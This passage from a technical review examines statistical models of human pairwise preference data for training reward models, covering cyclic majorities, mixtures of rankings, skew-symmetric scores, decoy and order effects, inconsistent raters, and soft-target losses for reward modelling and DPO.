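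√s_AC ≤ √s_AB + √s_BC.

Write x for μ_A − μ_B and y for μ_B − μ_C, neither of which is negative. The standardised difference for A and C is then

(x + y)/√s_AC ≥ (x + y)/(√s_AB + √s_BC).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of x/√s_AB and y/√s_BC, so it is at least the smaller of the two. Applying Φ to both sides gives the moderate form.

The strong form can fail. Let the mean utilities of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0, and let the standard deviations of the differences be 1 for A and B, 4 for B and C, and 4 for A and C. The standardised differences are then 1.0, 0.25 and 0.5, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.60 and 0.69. Raters might vote this way if A and B were similar detailed answers, with A slightly better, and C were a brief one. Most would prefer A to B, but their votes on C would depend mainly on taste.

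Even the moderate form excludes some votes that contain no cycle. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. All three majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C, but 0.60 is less than 0.70, so no Gaussian model fits these shares exactly, whatever its covariance. The closest fit treats the two responses in one of the first two pairs as near-duplicates, which lets it predict almost exactly 0.70 for that pair. It predicts about 0.65 for each of the other two pairs.

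### Fitting the Condorcet triple

In the Condorcet triple, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the majorities cycle. On these votes, no model, Gaussian or otherwise, can have an average log loss below 0.637, the loss from predicting 2/3 for each majority.

Each response wins half its votes, so a model with equal variances and no covariance ranks them all equally. Like Bradley-Terry, it predicts 0.50 for every pair, which puts its loss 0.057 per comparison above the minimum.

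A free covariance reduces the excess loss, but in a misleading way. The model can match one majority exactly, say the one for A over B, while predicting close to 0.50 for the other two pairs. It does this by giving A and B slightly different mean utilities and correlating their utilities so strongly that the difference between them varies little. For example, let each utility have a variance of 0.5, let A and B have a correlation of 0.99, and let C be independent of both. With a mean of 0.043 for A and 0 for the others, the model predicts 0.67 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.48 for C over A. The excess loss is then 0.042. As the correlation approaches 1, the loss approaches 0.038, and no covariance can reduce it further.

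The fitted covariance matrix wrongly makes A and B look like near-duplicates. The three responses play identical roles in the votes, so the model could equally well have paired B with C or C with A, and in practice sampling noise would determine which pair it was. An analyst who inspected the matrix might conclude that A and B say nearly the same thing. The fitted model also predicts that about half of raters would choose C as the best of the three, when the true share is a third.

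The rankings could even come from raters who share the same loadings. For example, two hidden tastes can be drawn as a plane, with the loadings of A, B and C pointing to 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If raters' tastes fall into three equal clusters at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, the clusters have exactly the three Condorcet rankings, and every pair of utilities has a correlation of −0.5. A Gaussian model given this true covariance predicts 0.50 for every pair, because it assumes that tastes are normally distributed and replaces the three clusters with a single cloud centred on zero. A personalised model that learns each rater's tastes without that assumption could represent the raters correctly.

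### Mixtures of rankings and their limit

A mixture model assigns a share of the raters to each possible ranking of the responses. If it assigns a third of them to each of the three Condorcet rankings, it fits the votes exactly.

Two groups of raters can produce a cyclic majority even if each group follows Bradley-Terry. Suppose 41% of raters have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other 59% have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Overall, 52% prefer A to B, 52% prefer B to C and 53% prefer C to A. The first group is smaller, but its preferences are strong enough to produce majorities for A over B and B over C. Its preference for A over C is even stronger, but this adds few votes because the probability was already close to 1. A developer who divides raters into types can therefore represent some cyclic majorities while still using Bradley-Terry for each type.

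Mixtures have a limit of their own. For any single ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, and at least one is. Averaging over the raters gives

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The same bound holds for every random-utility model without ties, because each draw of utilities ranks the responses. Conversely, any mixture of rankings is a random-utility model, because the analyst can assign utilities of 3, 2 and 1 to the responses in each ranking. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, credits the equivalence to Block and Marschak in 1960.

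The Condorcet triple, with a sum of exactly 2, lies on the boundary. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast the first adviser with a second, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70%. These majorities are transitive, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Unlike the first adviser's choices, the second's can't come from varying but consistent preferences, even though they look more orderly.

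With up to five responses, shares that satisfy the bound for every triple always fit some mixture of rankings. With more responses, further conditions apply. The companion paper gives 910 inequalities for six responses, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight, so an analyst with eight responses per prompt would have to search for a fitting mixture numerically instead of checking every inequality.

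Pairwise shares seldom determine the mixture of rankings. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so the mixture has five free weights, but the votes supply only three numbers. If every share is 0.5, half the raters could rank the responses A, B, C and half C, B, A, or all six rankings could be equally common. The Condorcet triple is an exception. Its shares sum to 2, so only the three rankings that make two of the statements true can have any weight, and the shares fix each weight at a third.

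### Errors that belong to a pair

If the dataset records who cast each vote, cycles within one rater's votes cause a more immediate problem. *Thurstonian Covariance and Correlation Structures for Multiple Judgment Paired Comparison Data* points out that Thurstone's model gives every cyclic pattern a probability of zero when each rater judges all the pairs. One rater who votes in a cycle would therefore make the likelihood of the whole dataset zero.

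The psychologist Yoshio Takane solved this by adding an error that belongs to the pair instead of to either response. A rater prefers A to B when

U_A − U_B + e_AB > 0,

where e_AB is normal with mean zero and is independent of the utilities. The three errors in a triad need not cancel, so a rater can now vote in a cycle. Suppose all mean utilities are equal and every difference in utility has the same variance. If the errors are independent and account for a tenth of the total variance of each comparison, about 3% of raters vote in a cycle. If they account for half, 13% do, and as they come to dominate, the figure approaches the coin-flip rate of 25%.

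Majorities still can't cycle, because the sign of the mean difference still decides the majority. The error only adds its variance ω² under the square root, which gives Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_AB + ω²)). If ω² is the same for every pair, moderate stochastic transitivity also survives. If each pair has its own error variance, the denominators no longer have to satisfy the triangle inequality. A large error variance for A and C can then move their probability towards 0.5 without changing the probabilities for the other pairs. This is enough to fit the second adviser exactly, and it lowers the best excess loss for the Condorcet triple to 0.019. But it requires an extra parameter for every pair, which can do little more than fit that pair's votes.

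Tsai and Böckenholt (2006), in *Modelling intransitive preferences*, allow a response's utility to shift from one comparison to the next, with the shifts related to one another. In the more general version that *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes, the deciding quantity is

U_A − U_B + V_A(B) − V_B(A),

where V_A(B) is the random change in how the rater values A when comparing it with B. The analyst estimates how these changes vary together. If the changes that favour A over B, B over C and C over A tend to occur in the same rater, many raters can be cyclic. Every rater could even be cyclic, but only if half went round one way and half the other. If more than half had the same cycle, the majorities would cycle too, which the zero means of the V terms rule out.

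Tsai and Böckenholt applied their approach to a replication of a famous experiment on gambles and report that it can account for both transitive and intransitive preferences. However, the general model has many unknowns. Three responses already require six V terms, and the review contains no results on which restrictions would make the model identifiable. Tsai and Böckenholt avoided this problem by making the covariance of the V terms depend on very few parameters.

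With only one vote per rater on each pair, none of these models can show whether a rater would repeat the cycle.

### Scoring pairs instead of responses

To represent cyclic majorities directly, a model can give the pair a score that is not a difference between two utilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model, in which a network turns each response into a list of numbers. In the simplest version the list has two entries, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, and the score is

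s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The logistic function turns the score into the probability of preferring A. The score is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses reverses its sign, so the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to 1. If the second entry is 1 for every response, the score becomes a₁ − b₁ and the model is Bradley-Terry.

If each response is drawn as an arrow from the origin, the score is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. A therefore beats every response whose arrow lies less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, give scores of log 2, or 0.69, around the cycle, which produce the Condorcet probabilities of 2/3. Two entries per response can reproduce any three pairwise probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues prove that longer lists can reproduce any number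 of pairwise probabilities.

The models in this section can be compared by the shares they are able to fit exactly:

| A over B, B over C, C over A | Equal variances | Shared covariance | Mixture of rankings | Separate error variance for each pair | Skew-symmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.60, 0.31 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.40 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
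| 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The skew-symmetric score can fit everything, including noise, which is sometimes a disadvantage. In the earlier example with ten votes per pair, it would treat the discrepancy that least squares smoothed out as a preference, although that discrepancy could easily have arisen by chance.

Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on a test of cyclic preferences that they built themselves, where Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. They also report higher accuracy than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench. With their method, comparing 64 responses takes 64 passes through the network, instead of the 2,016 needed when a network reads each pair of responses together.

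Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in the purely skew-symmetric form. Suppose three mediocre answers form a cycle and a fourth answer beats them all. In two dimensions, the arrows representing the three answers must surround the origin, but the fourth answer can beat only those whose arrows lie on one side of its own, so the model cannot represent this ordinary situation. Adding dimensions lets the model represent a dominant answer for some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which it cannot.

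Their remedy adds an ordinary reward score to the skew-symmetric one:

s(A, B) = r_A − r_B + cyclic term.

For a small set of responses, the split is easy to compute by hand if every pair has a known log-odds score. A response's reward r is its average score against all the responses, counting its score against itself as 0. The cyclic term for a pair is its log-odds minus the difference between the two rewards. The second adviser's log-odds are 2.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and −0.85 for C over A. The rewards for A, B and C are therefore 1.02, 0 and −1.02, and the cyclic term is 1.18 for each of A over B, B over C and C over A.

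On RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues report consistent improvements over Bradley-Terry and the general preference model, including 1.23% with the small model Gemma-2B-it. The gain was clearest on questions with several equally good answers. The extra flexibility can therefore help, but benchmark accuracy alone can't establish that the human preferences in the training data were cyclic, because a network with more outputs may also learn the transitive part of those preferences better.

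Models that allow intransitive preferences are harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model with a concave log-likelihood can represent a cycle. Let f(i, j) be the probability of preferring i to j as a function of the two responses' parameters, and suppose that log f is concave and that f exceeds 0.5 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Each response appears once in each position, so averaging the three pairs of parameters gives (m, m), where m is the mean of the three responses' parameters. Concavity then implies that f(m, m) also exceeds 0.5, which is a contradiction because a response compared with an identical one must win with probability 0.5. A fit that allows cycles can therefore get stuck at a local maximum, unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. This matters less for a reward model, since training a neural network already carries that risk.

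### Whether people are intransitive

The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 asked people to choose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Eight people, selected from 18 because they seemed prone to intransitive choices, judged each of the ten pairs 20 times. Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more often, and concluded that some people's preferences were cyclic.

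Regenwetter and colleagues dispute both Tversky's definition of intransitivity and his statistics. Their example of the adviser shows that a person whose preferences change from day to day can have cyclic majorities without ever holding a cyclic preference. They therefore tested whether each person's choices satisfied the bound that applies to mixtures of rankings. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated the bound, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also note that an earlier reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, the condition Tversky used.

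They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and added two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 combinations of person and gamble set, two violated the bound significantly, both from the same person. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled choices across participants. Twelve violated the bound, four of them significantly, which is close to the five or so false alarms expected from a 5% test. Pooled data are little help in judging individuals, but these results suggest that mixtures of rankings fit most group choices between a few options.

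Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, replies that choice shares can't establish whether a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose a person's preferences follow one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time and the ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time. The person then chooses X over Y and Y over Z two-thirds of the time, and Z over X one-third of the time. These shares satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the bound, even though the preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time. Conversely, suppose a person always prefers X to Y to Z but errs on 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z and 30% between X and Z. The shares for the same three choices are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. These are the second adviser's shares, and they break the bound even though the person's preferences are transitive.

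Birnbaum also objects that Regenwetter and colleagues assumed independent choices, although people tend to keep a preference for a while before changing it. In his true-and-error model, he asks each question twice within a short session and assumes that a person's real preference doesn't change between the two. If each answer is wrong with probability e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. With three comparisons, each asked twice, there are 64 possible patterns of answers. The analyst uses their frequencies to estimate an error rate for each comparison and the probability of each of the eight underlying patterns of preference, including the two cycles.

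In his experiment, 22 people answered every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their preferences during the study. The gambles came from a study by Butler and Pogrebna, who had designed them to produce cycles. In one set of three, the first gamble had a two-thirds chance of paying 15 pounds and a one-third chance of paying 3, the second always paid 10, and the third had a one-third chance of paying 27 and a two-thirds chance of paying 5. When the gambles are played independently, the first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. A person who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

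Birnbaum's repeated questions are better evidence about individuals than choice shares, because they can separate errors from preferences. The answers make it hard to maintain that people are always transitive. But the gambles were chosen to provoke cycles, so seven in 22 does not estimate how common cycles are in general. Regenwetter's criticism of Tversky, that cyclic majorities do not prove that anyone's preferences are cyclic, also still holds.

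### Cycles among raters of model responses

Claims about cycles in preference data for language models rest mostly on theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can agree with every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle. When the paper's simulations drew the proportions of the six rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the simulated populations had a cyclic majority. The paper also proves that, for a panel of at least three raters with random rankings, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

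The cycles in the second theorem arise because a finite panel is a noisy sample of the population and a long list of responses contains many close calls, so the theorem doesn't imply that human preferences are almost certainly cyclic. Its rankings come from the Luce model, which fills each place in turn, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. Under this model, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a random rater prefers one response to another, so the majorities of the whole population never cycle when the weights differ. A small panel can still have a cyclic majority by chance, as three raters who rank three responses completely at random do one time in 18. A reward model that ignored such a cycle would often predict new raters' votes better than one that reproduced it.

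Even a real cycle need not affect which response is best. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses beat one another in a cycle by majorities of 51% to 54%, while a fourth beats each of them by majorities of 51% to 53%. A Bradley-Terry model cannot match every majority, but it still gives the fourth response the highest score because that response wins the most votes overall.

These theorems and simulations do not measure how often human raters have cyclic preferences among model responses, and neither does Zhang and colleagues' constructed test. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 can't be used to measure this, because they have only two responses per prompt. A developer would need raters to judge all three pairs among three responses, and to judge each pair twice with other tasks in between.

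The two rounds would show how many cycles to expect from error alone. If a rater has a consistent ranking and makes each error independently with probability e, the votes form a cycle in two cases: when only the comparison between the top and bottom responses is wrong, or when only the other two are. The total probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e),

which is half the rate at which raters reverse their own votes. If 18% of votes change between rounds, about 9% of triads should be cyclic even if every rater is consistent.

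Repeated cycles are more informative. At the same 10% error rate, a consistent rater shows the same cycle in both rounds 0.7% of the time, and a reliably cyclic rater does so 53% of the time. If 5% of raters were reliably cyclic on a given triad, about 33 in 1,000 would repeat a cycle, compared with 7 if none were. Error rates are higher for close pairs than for clear ones, so an analyst should estimate e separately for each pair, as Birnbaum does, before treating excess repeated cycles as evidence against a single utility scale.

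## Raters whose choices depend on context

Some of the context that affects raters' choices is in the input, which includes the prompt and the rating instructions. Raters may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another, or follow instructions that prioritize safety. A reward model that receives the prompt and the instructions can learn to give the same response a different utility in each case. Other context comes from the comparison process, such as which response is on the left, what other responses are on the screen and what the rater judged a minute earlier. An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time, without this information.

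### Regularity

Regularity is the rule that adding an option to a set never raises the share of raters who choose an option already in it. If half of raters choose A over B, at most half should choose A from A, B and C.

Every random-utility model obeys regularity if adding C doesn't change the utilities of A and B. Whenever A has the highest utility of the three, it also has a higher utility than B. The draws in which A wins the three-way choice are therefore a subset of the draws in which it beats B, so adding C can't raise the probability of choosing A. This argument doesn't depend on how the utilities covary, so no covariance matrix can produce a violation.

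Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, describe a hypothetical diner who refuses to order the most expensive dish on the menu. Adding an even more expensive dish makes the original one acceptable, so its share of orders rises. A rater who avoids the longest answer on the screen would violate regularity in the same way.

### What a third option can do

Psychologists and marketing researchers have named three effects of adding an option:

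| Effect | Result of adding a third option | Can a shared covariance produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | It takes more votes from the option it resembles | Yes |
| Compromise | An option gains when it becomes the middle one | Only as a gain relative to one rival, and only if the extremes are correlated |
| Attraction | An inferior option helps the better option it resembles | No, if the better option's own share rises |

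The duplicate answers A and A′ earlier were an example of the similarity effect. Huber and colleagues credit Hausman and Wise with extending Thurstone's model to cover the effect through positive covariance.

A covariance model fits the compromise effect much less well. Let A be a brief answer, B a medium one and C a detailed one, with equal mean utilities and variances of 1. Suppose the utilities of answers of neighbouring length have a correlation of 0.5, and those of A and C are uncorrelated. In a three-way choice, B then wins 25% of votes and the others 37.5% each. A and B split the votes evenly without C, but adding C leaves B with only 40% of the votes that go to A or B, so becoming the middle option has lowered B's share relative to A.

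A compromise effect requires the utilities of the two extremes, A and C, to be more correlated with each other than with the utility of the middle option, B. If A and C have a correlation of 0.5 and B is independent of both, adding C raises B's share of the votes that go to A or B from 50% to 56%. B's share of all votes still falls from 50% to 38%, as regularity requires.

Regularity also limits how much adding an inferior option, or decoy, can help the target, which is the option it resembles. Suppose the target wins 50% of votes against a competitor. If 2% of people choose the decoy when it is added, the target can get at most 50% of all votes, which is 51% of those that go to the target or the competitor. A covariance model can't explain a larger gain.

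### The decoy experiment

Huber and colleagues tested for larger gains with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. In one problem, the target was a six-pack of beer costing $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and the competitor cost $2.60 with a rating of 70. The decoy cost $1.80 with a rating of 40, so it was clearly worse than the target but still cheaper than the competitor.

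In a comparison between groups of students, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share rose in 18 of 24 combinations of product, target and type of decoy. Two weeks later, 93 of the students made the choices again without the decoys. For these students, the effect was smaller, with the target's share at 56% with the decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students repeated their earlier answers.

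Decoys that extended the range of the target's weaker attribute, like the beer rated 40, raised the target's share by about 13 points. Decoys that added an intermediate level of the target's stronger attribute, such as a $2.20 beer rated 50, raised it by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. One explanation is that a wider range of quality makes the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. But then a decoy rated 30 should have worked better than one rated 40, and the more extreme decoys did not work better.

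### Replication outside numerical options

The attraction effect may depend on describing options with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found no attraction effect in any of 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. In one study, adding a diluted grape drink even lowered the share of people choosing the normal one from 53% to 39%, although this result narrowly missed significance.

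They then offered the same options in two formats:

| Options | Format of one attribute | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Percentage chance | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, 507 people | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Other gambles, 791 people | Percentage chance | 21% | 37% |
| Other gambles, 791 people | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Picture quality score | 33% | 57% |
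| Televisions, 240 people | Photo | 53% | 35% |

A repeat of the television study, with about 4,000 web users, again found an attraction effect when the options had scores but not when they had photos. The fall from 53% to 35% did not recur. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate five earlier studies that had reported the effect with less stylised options.

Chatbot answers are more like the photos than the scores, because raters read them and form their own impression of quality. A decoy answer may therefore have little effect on raters' choices, though showing numerical scores beside the answers could restore the effect. These are inferences from experiments on consumer choices, none of which used model responses.

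MultiPref and HelpSteer3 ask raters to compare only two responses at a time, so third-option effects also can't occur within a comparison. They could affect a dataset in which raters rank several responses on one screen and the developer splits each ranking into pairs.

### When a response keeps the same utility

An analyst could allow for context by letting the means or covariances vary from pair to pair. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2011) show in *Selectivity in Probabilistic Causality* that Thurstone's general model becomes unfalsifiable if the covariance can depend on the pair without restriction.

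To see why, take three responses with the second adviser's shares: 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C. Set their means to 2, 1 and 0. The normal scores of the shares are 1.28, 1.28 and 0.52. Dividing each gap between means by the matching score gives standard deviations of 0.78, 0.78 and 3.81 for the three differences, and the model then fits every share exactly. The same steps work for any shares whose majorities follow a ranking. If the means can change too, the model can fit cycles.

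The model can fit more patterns of votes than Case V because it has at least one free parameter for each pair of responses. With eight responses, that means at least 28 parameters, compared with seven in Case V. However, votes on one pair no longer help to estimate another, so the model can't make a prediction for a pair that nobody has compared.

A useful model therefore has to restrict what can change. Dzhafarov and Kujala's condition is called selective influence. It requires a random source R whose distribution does not depend on which responses the rater is comparing. Each utility must then be a function of R and of that response alone:

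U_A = f(R, A) and U_B = g(R, B).

The functions f and g can differ because the first and second positions on the screen may affect raters differently. In a given position, A's utility is then the same random variable whether the other response is B or C. The factor model meets this condition, with R consisting of the rater's tastes and the noise terms.

Each response's utility can have the same mean and variance in every comparison even when no joint distribution fits all the comparisons. In the example with three responses, every utility could have a variance of 4 in every comparison, with covariances chosen separately for each pair. But if position makes no difference, no joint distribution of the three utilities fits all three comparisons, because the standard deviation of A − C (3.81) is greater than the sum of the standard deviations of A − B and B − C (1.56).

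Correlation between utilities doesn't by itself violate selective influence. Suppose a rater pays attention 80% of the time. The mean utilities of A and B are 2 and 1 when the rater is attentive and 0 otherwise, and the noise is independent. Across all judgments, the utilities have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.32. Selective influence still holds as long as attention doesn't depend on the responses. If raters stop reading when both responses are long, the distribution of R changes with the pair and selective influence fails.

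### Correcting for order

A shared covariance gives a pair the same probability in both orders, so a model of order effects needs a separate term for position. Let g be the standardised utility gap between A and B, and let b be the advantage of coming first. Then

P(A chosen when first) = Φ(g + b)

P(A chosen when second) = Φ(g − b).

Suppose 85% of raters choose A when it comes first and 45% choose it when it comes second. The corresponding normal scores are 1.036 and −0.126. Half their sum is the preference for A, g = 0.455, and half their difference is the order effect, b = 0.581. Without the order effect, the target for A is Φ(0.455) = 0.676, whereas averaging the two shares gives 0.65.

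If g is positive, the average is always above 0.5 but below Φ(g). Showing each order equally often therefore preserves the direction of the majority but makes the preference look weaker. The average is still the right target for predicting votes on pairs shown in random order, but a reward model that should reflect only the responses needs the corrected target, Φ(g).

The correction matters more when one order is shown more often than the other. Suppose five raters all saw A first and four of them chose it. The raw share is 0.80, which corresponds to a normal score of 0.842. Subtracting an order effect of 0.581 leaves 0.261, which gives a target of 0.60.

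The size of the correction depends on how order affects raters. The same two shares would arise if 40% of raters always chose the first response and 75% of the others preferred A:

| Assumption | Target for A |
|---|---|
| Average of the two orders | 0.650 |
| Constant shift on the normal scale | 0.676 |
| Constant shift on the logistic scale | 0.683 |
| 40% of raters always choose the first response | 0.750 |

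Pairs with a clear winner can help the developer choose between these explanations. Suppose 98% of raters would prefer A if order had no effect. With a constant shift on the normal scale, A would win more than 99% of votes when shown first and 93% when shown second. If instead 40% of raters always chose the first response, A would win 99% when shown first and 59% when shown second.

A developer should estimate the order effect from many pairs together. With 20 votes in each order, the corrected target of 0.676 has a standard error of about 0.08, which is three times the difference between that target and the simple average.

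### Learning context effects from features

A model can also adjust the importance of a response's features to the set in which it appears. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, do this with the linear context logit:

P(i chosen from C) ∝ exp[(θ + A·x_C)ᵀxᵢ].

Here xᵢ lists the features of option i, x_C is the average of these lists over the set C, and θ gives the base weight of each feature. The matrix A determines how the average features change the weights. In the paper's restaurant example, a higher average price makes diners care more about the wine list and less about fast service. With d features, the model has d² + d parameters, and its log-likelihood is concave.

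Identifying the parameters requires at least d + 1 choice sets, none of whose average features is a weighted sum of the others' with possibly negative weights that add up to 1. The options within the sets must also vary enough.

Pairwise votes create a further ambiguity. Suppose the only feature is length x, in hundreds of words, and its weight is 3 minus the average length of the pair. The score gap between responses of lengths x and y is then

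(3 − (x + y)/2)(x − y) = (3x − x²/2) − (3y − y²/2).

The context model, in which raters care less about length when both answers are long, predicts the same votes on pairs as a fixed-utility model in which utility peaks at 300 words. Adding a third answer can distinguish the two models. Between answers of 200 and 300 words, both predict that 62% of raters choose the longer one. If a 700-word answer is added, the fixed-utility model still predicts 62% among raters who choose one of the original two, but the context model predicts 27%.

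Tomlinson and Benson found that models with context effects fit significantly better than the ordinary logit in four of seven general choice datasets and in all 13 social networks they studied. They caution that these effects are correlations. For example, hotel users picked more expensive rooms when the search results had high star ratings, but this may be because people who want luxury search for it.

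A better fit did not always mean better predictions. The context model fitted sushi choices significantly better, but on held-out choices it ranked the chosen item slightly lower on average. One of the text-message networks showed the same pattern. Predictions improved in most of the other datasets, including choices among six hypothetical cars.

Other models allow more complicated effects. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, extend the logit with a model they describe as a second-order approximation to a general choice system. Tomlinson and Benson object that effects tied to individual items can't be applied to items absent from the training data. This is a serious drawback when every prompt has new responses. *DeepHalo* (2026) proposes a neural network that can approximate any context-dependent choice function when options have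 no features, and describes earlier methods as trading off flexibility against transparency.

### Stable preferences behind changing choices

People with stable preferences can still make choices that break regularity. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, adapt a psychological model in which people have fixed utilities but perceive them imperfectly. A person gets a noisy estimate of each option's utility and a noisy impression of which option is better on each attribute, then combines the two and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Seeing that the target beats a decoy is evidence that the target is good, so adding the decoy can raise the target's share of choices.

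Computing these choice probabilities exactly is impractical, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. They also built a combined version that adds Tomlinson and Benson's adjustment of feature weights. The table gives the total log loss on held-out human choices (lower is better).

| Data | Bradley-Terry | Linear context logit | Human-like model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
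| Hotels, three options | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts, pairs | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars, six options | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties, three options | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model's loss was 1% to 6% lower than Bradley-Terry's. The choices in the hotel and property data were designed to provoke context effects, so the gain on ordinary choices could be smaller.

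The human-like model recovered utilities much more accurately. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to pairwise judgments of which voting district was more compact, then compared its ranking with other participants' rankings. The average Kendall's τ was 0.62 for the human-like model, 0.29 for the linear context logit and 0.16 for Bradley-Terry. The linear context logit had predicted the pairwise choices better, so good predictions don't guarantee accurate utilities. The evidence is limited to six sets of districts, and all the models assumed that utility was linear in the features.

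De Peuter and colleagues cite reports of context effects in perceptual judgments and in jays and honeybees. These reports are hard to reconcile with Frederick and colleagues' results, so how widely the effects occur remains in dispute. The human-like model works only with sets of a fixed size and has not yet been applied to language-model responses. Applying it to them would require a list of features for each response, and the model does not include how raters read and interpret the text.

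### Preferences made up during the task

Some raters may have no stable utility to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference labels mix four kinds of response:

- Genuine preferences reflect what the rater values, though some are only partly formed.
- Constructed preferences are ones that the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
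- Non-attitudes are answers from raters who have no preference but must give one.
- Measurement artifacts come from problems such as a confusing task.

The researchers looked for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to one request for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. Across prompts the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

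Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These numbers don't show how common either type is among all labels, because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency. They also relied on their own reading of the content to classify each case. The person who scored the greeting may have been comparing it with other replies, which would be a context effect rather than the absence of a preference.

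In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and removing the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in scores may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. PluriHarms leaves open whether removing the less consistent raters would improve a reward model.

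They accept the random-utility interpretation for many constructed preferences. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on a weak preference for A can be reasonable. But they object that the model can't distinguish this case from non-attitudes or from choices that follow the wording or the order. Suppose 40% of raters toss a coin and 90% of the rest prefer A. A then gets 74% of the votes, which looks like a moderate preference even though the raters with an opinion largely agree.

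Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these influences need different treatments rather than one richer noise model that includes them all. They say developers should exclude or downweight non-attitudes, redesign tasks that produce artifacts, and interpret constructed preferences with caution. A richer model could estimate some of the differences, but only from data in which those differences are measurable. Repeating a small subset of pairs, some in the same order and some reversed, would measure how often raters change their choices and how much of that change comes from order.

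## Training on soft targets and testing them

To train a reward model on a soft target t, the developer uses the log loss with t as the label, also known as soft cross-entropy. If d is the gap between the two reward scores and q = σ(d), the loss is

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q).

As d rises, log q rises at the rate 1 − q and log(1 − q) falls at the rate q. The slope of the loss is therefore −t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q, which simplifies to

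q − t,

the predicted probability minus the target. Training widens the gap while the prediction is below the target and narrows it when the prediction is above. The two are equal at d = log(t/(1 − t)), which is 0.85 for a target of 0.70. For a target of 1, the slope is negative at every finite gap.

### The scale parameter in direct preference optimisation

In DPO, let Δ be the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the policy's odds of writing A rather than B, compared with the reference copy. The score gap is then βΔ, where β is the constant in DPO's formula, and the best value of Δ is log(t/(1 − t))/β. For a target of 0.70:

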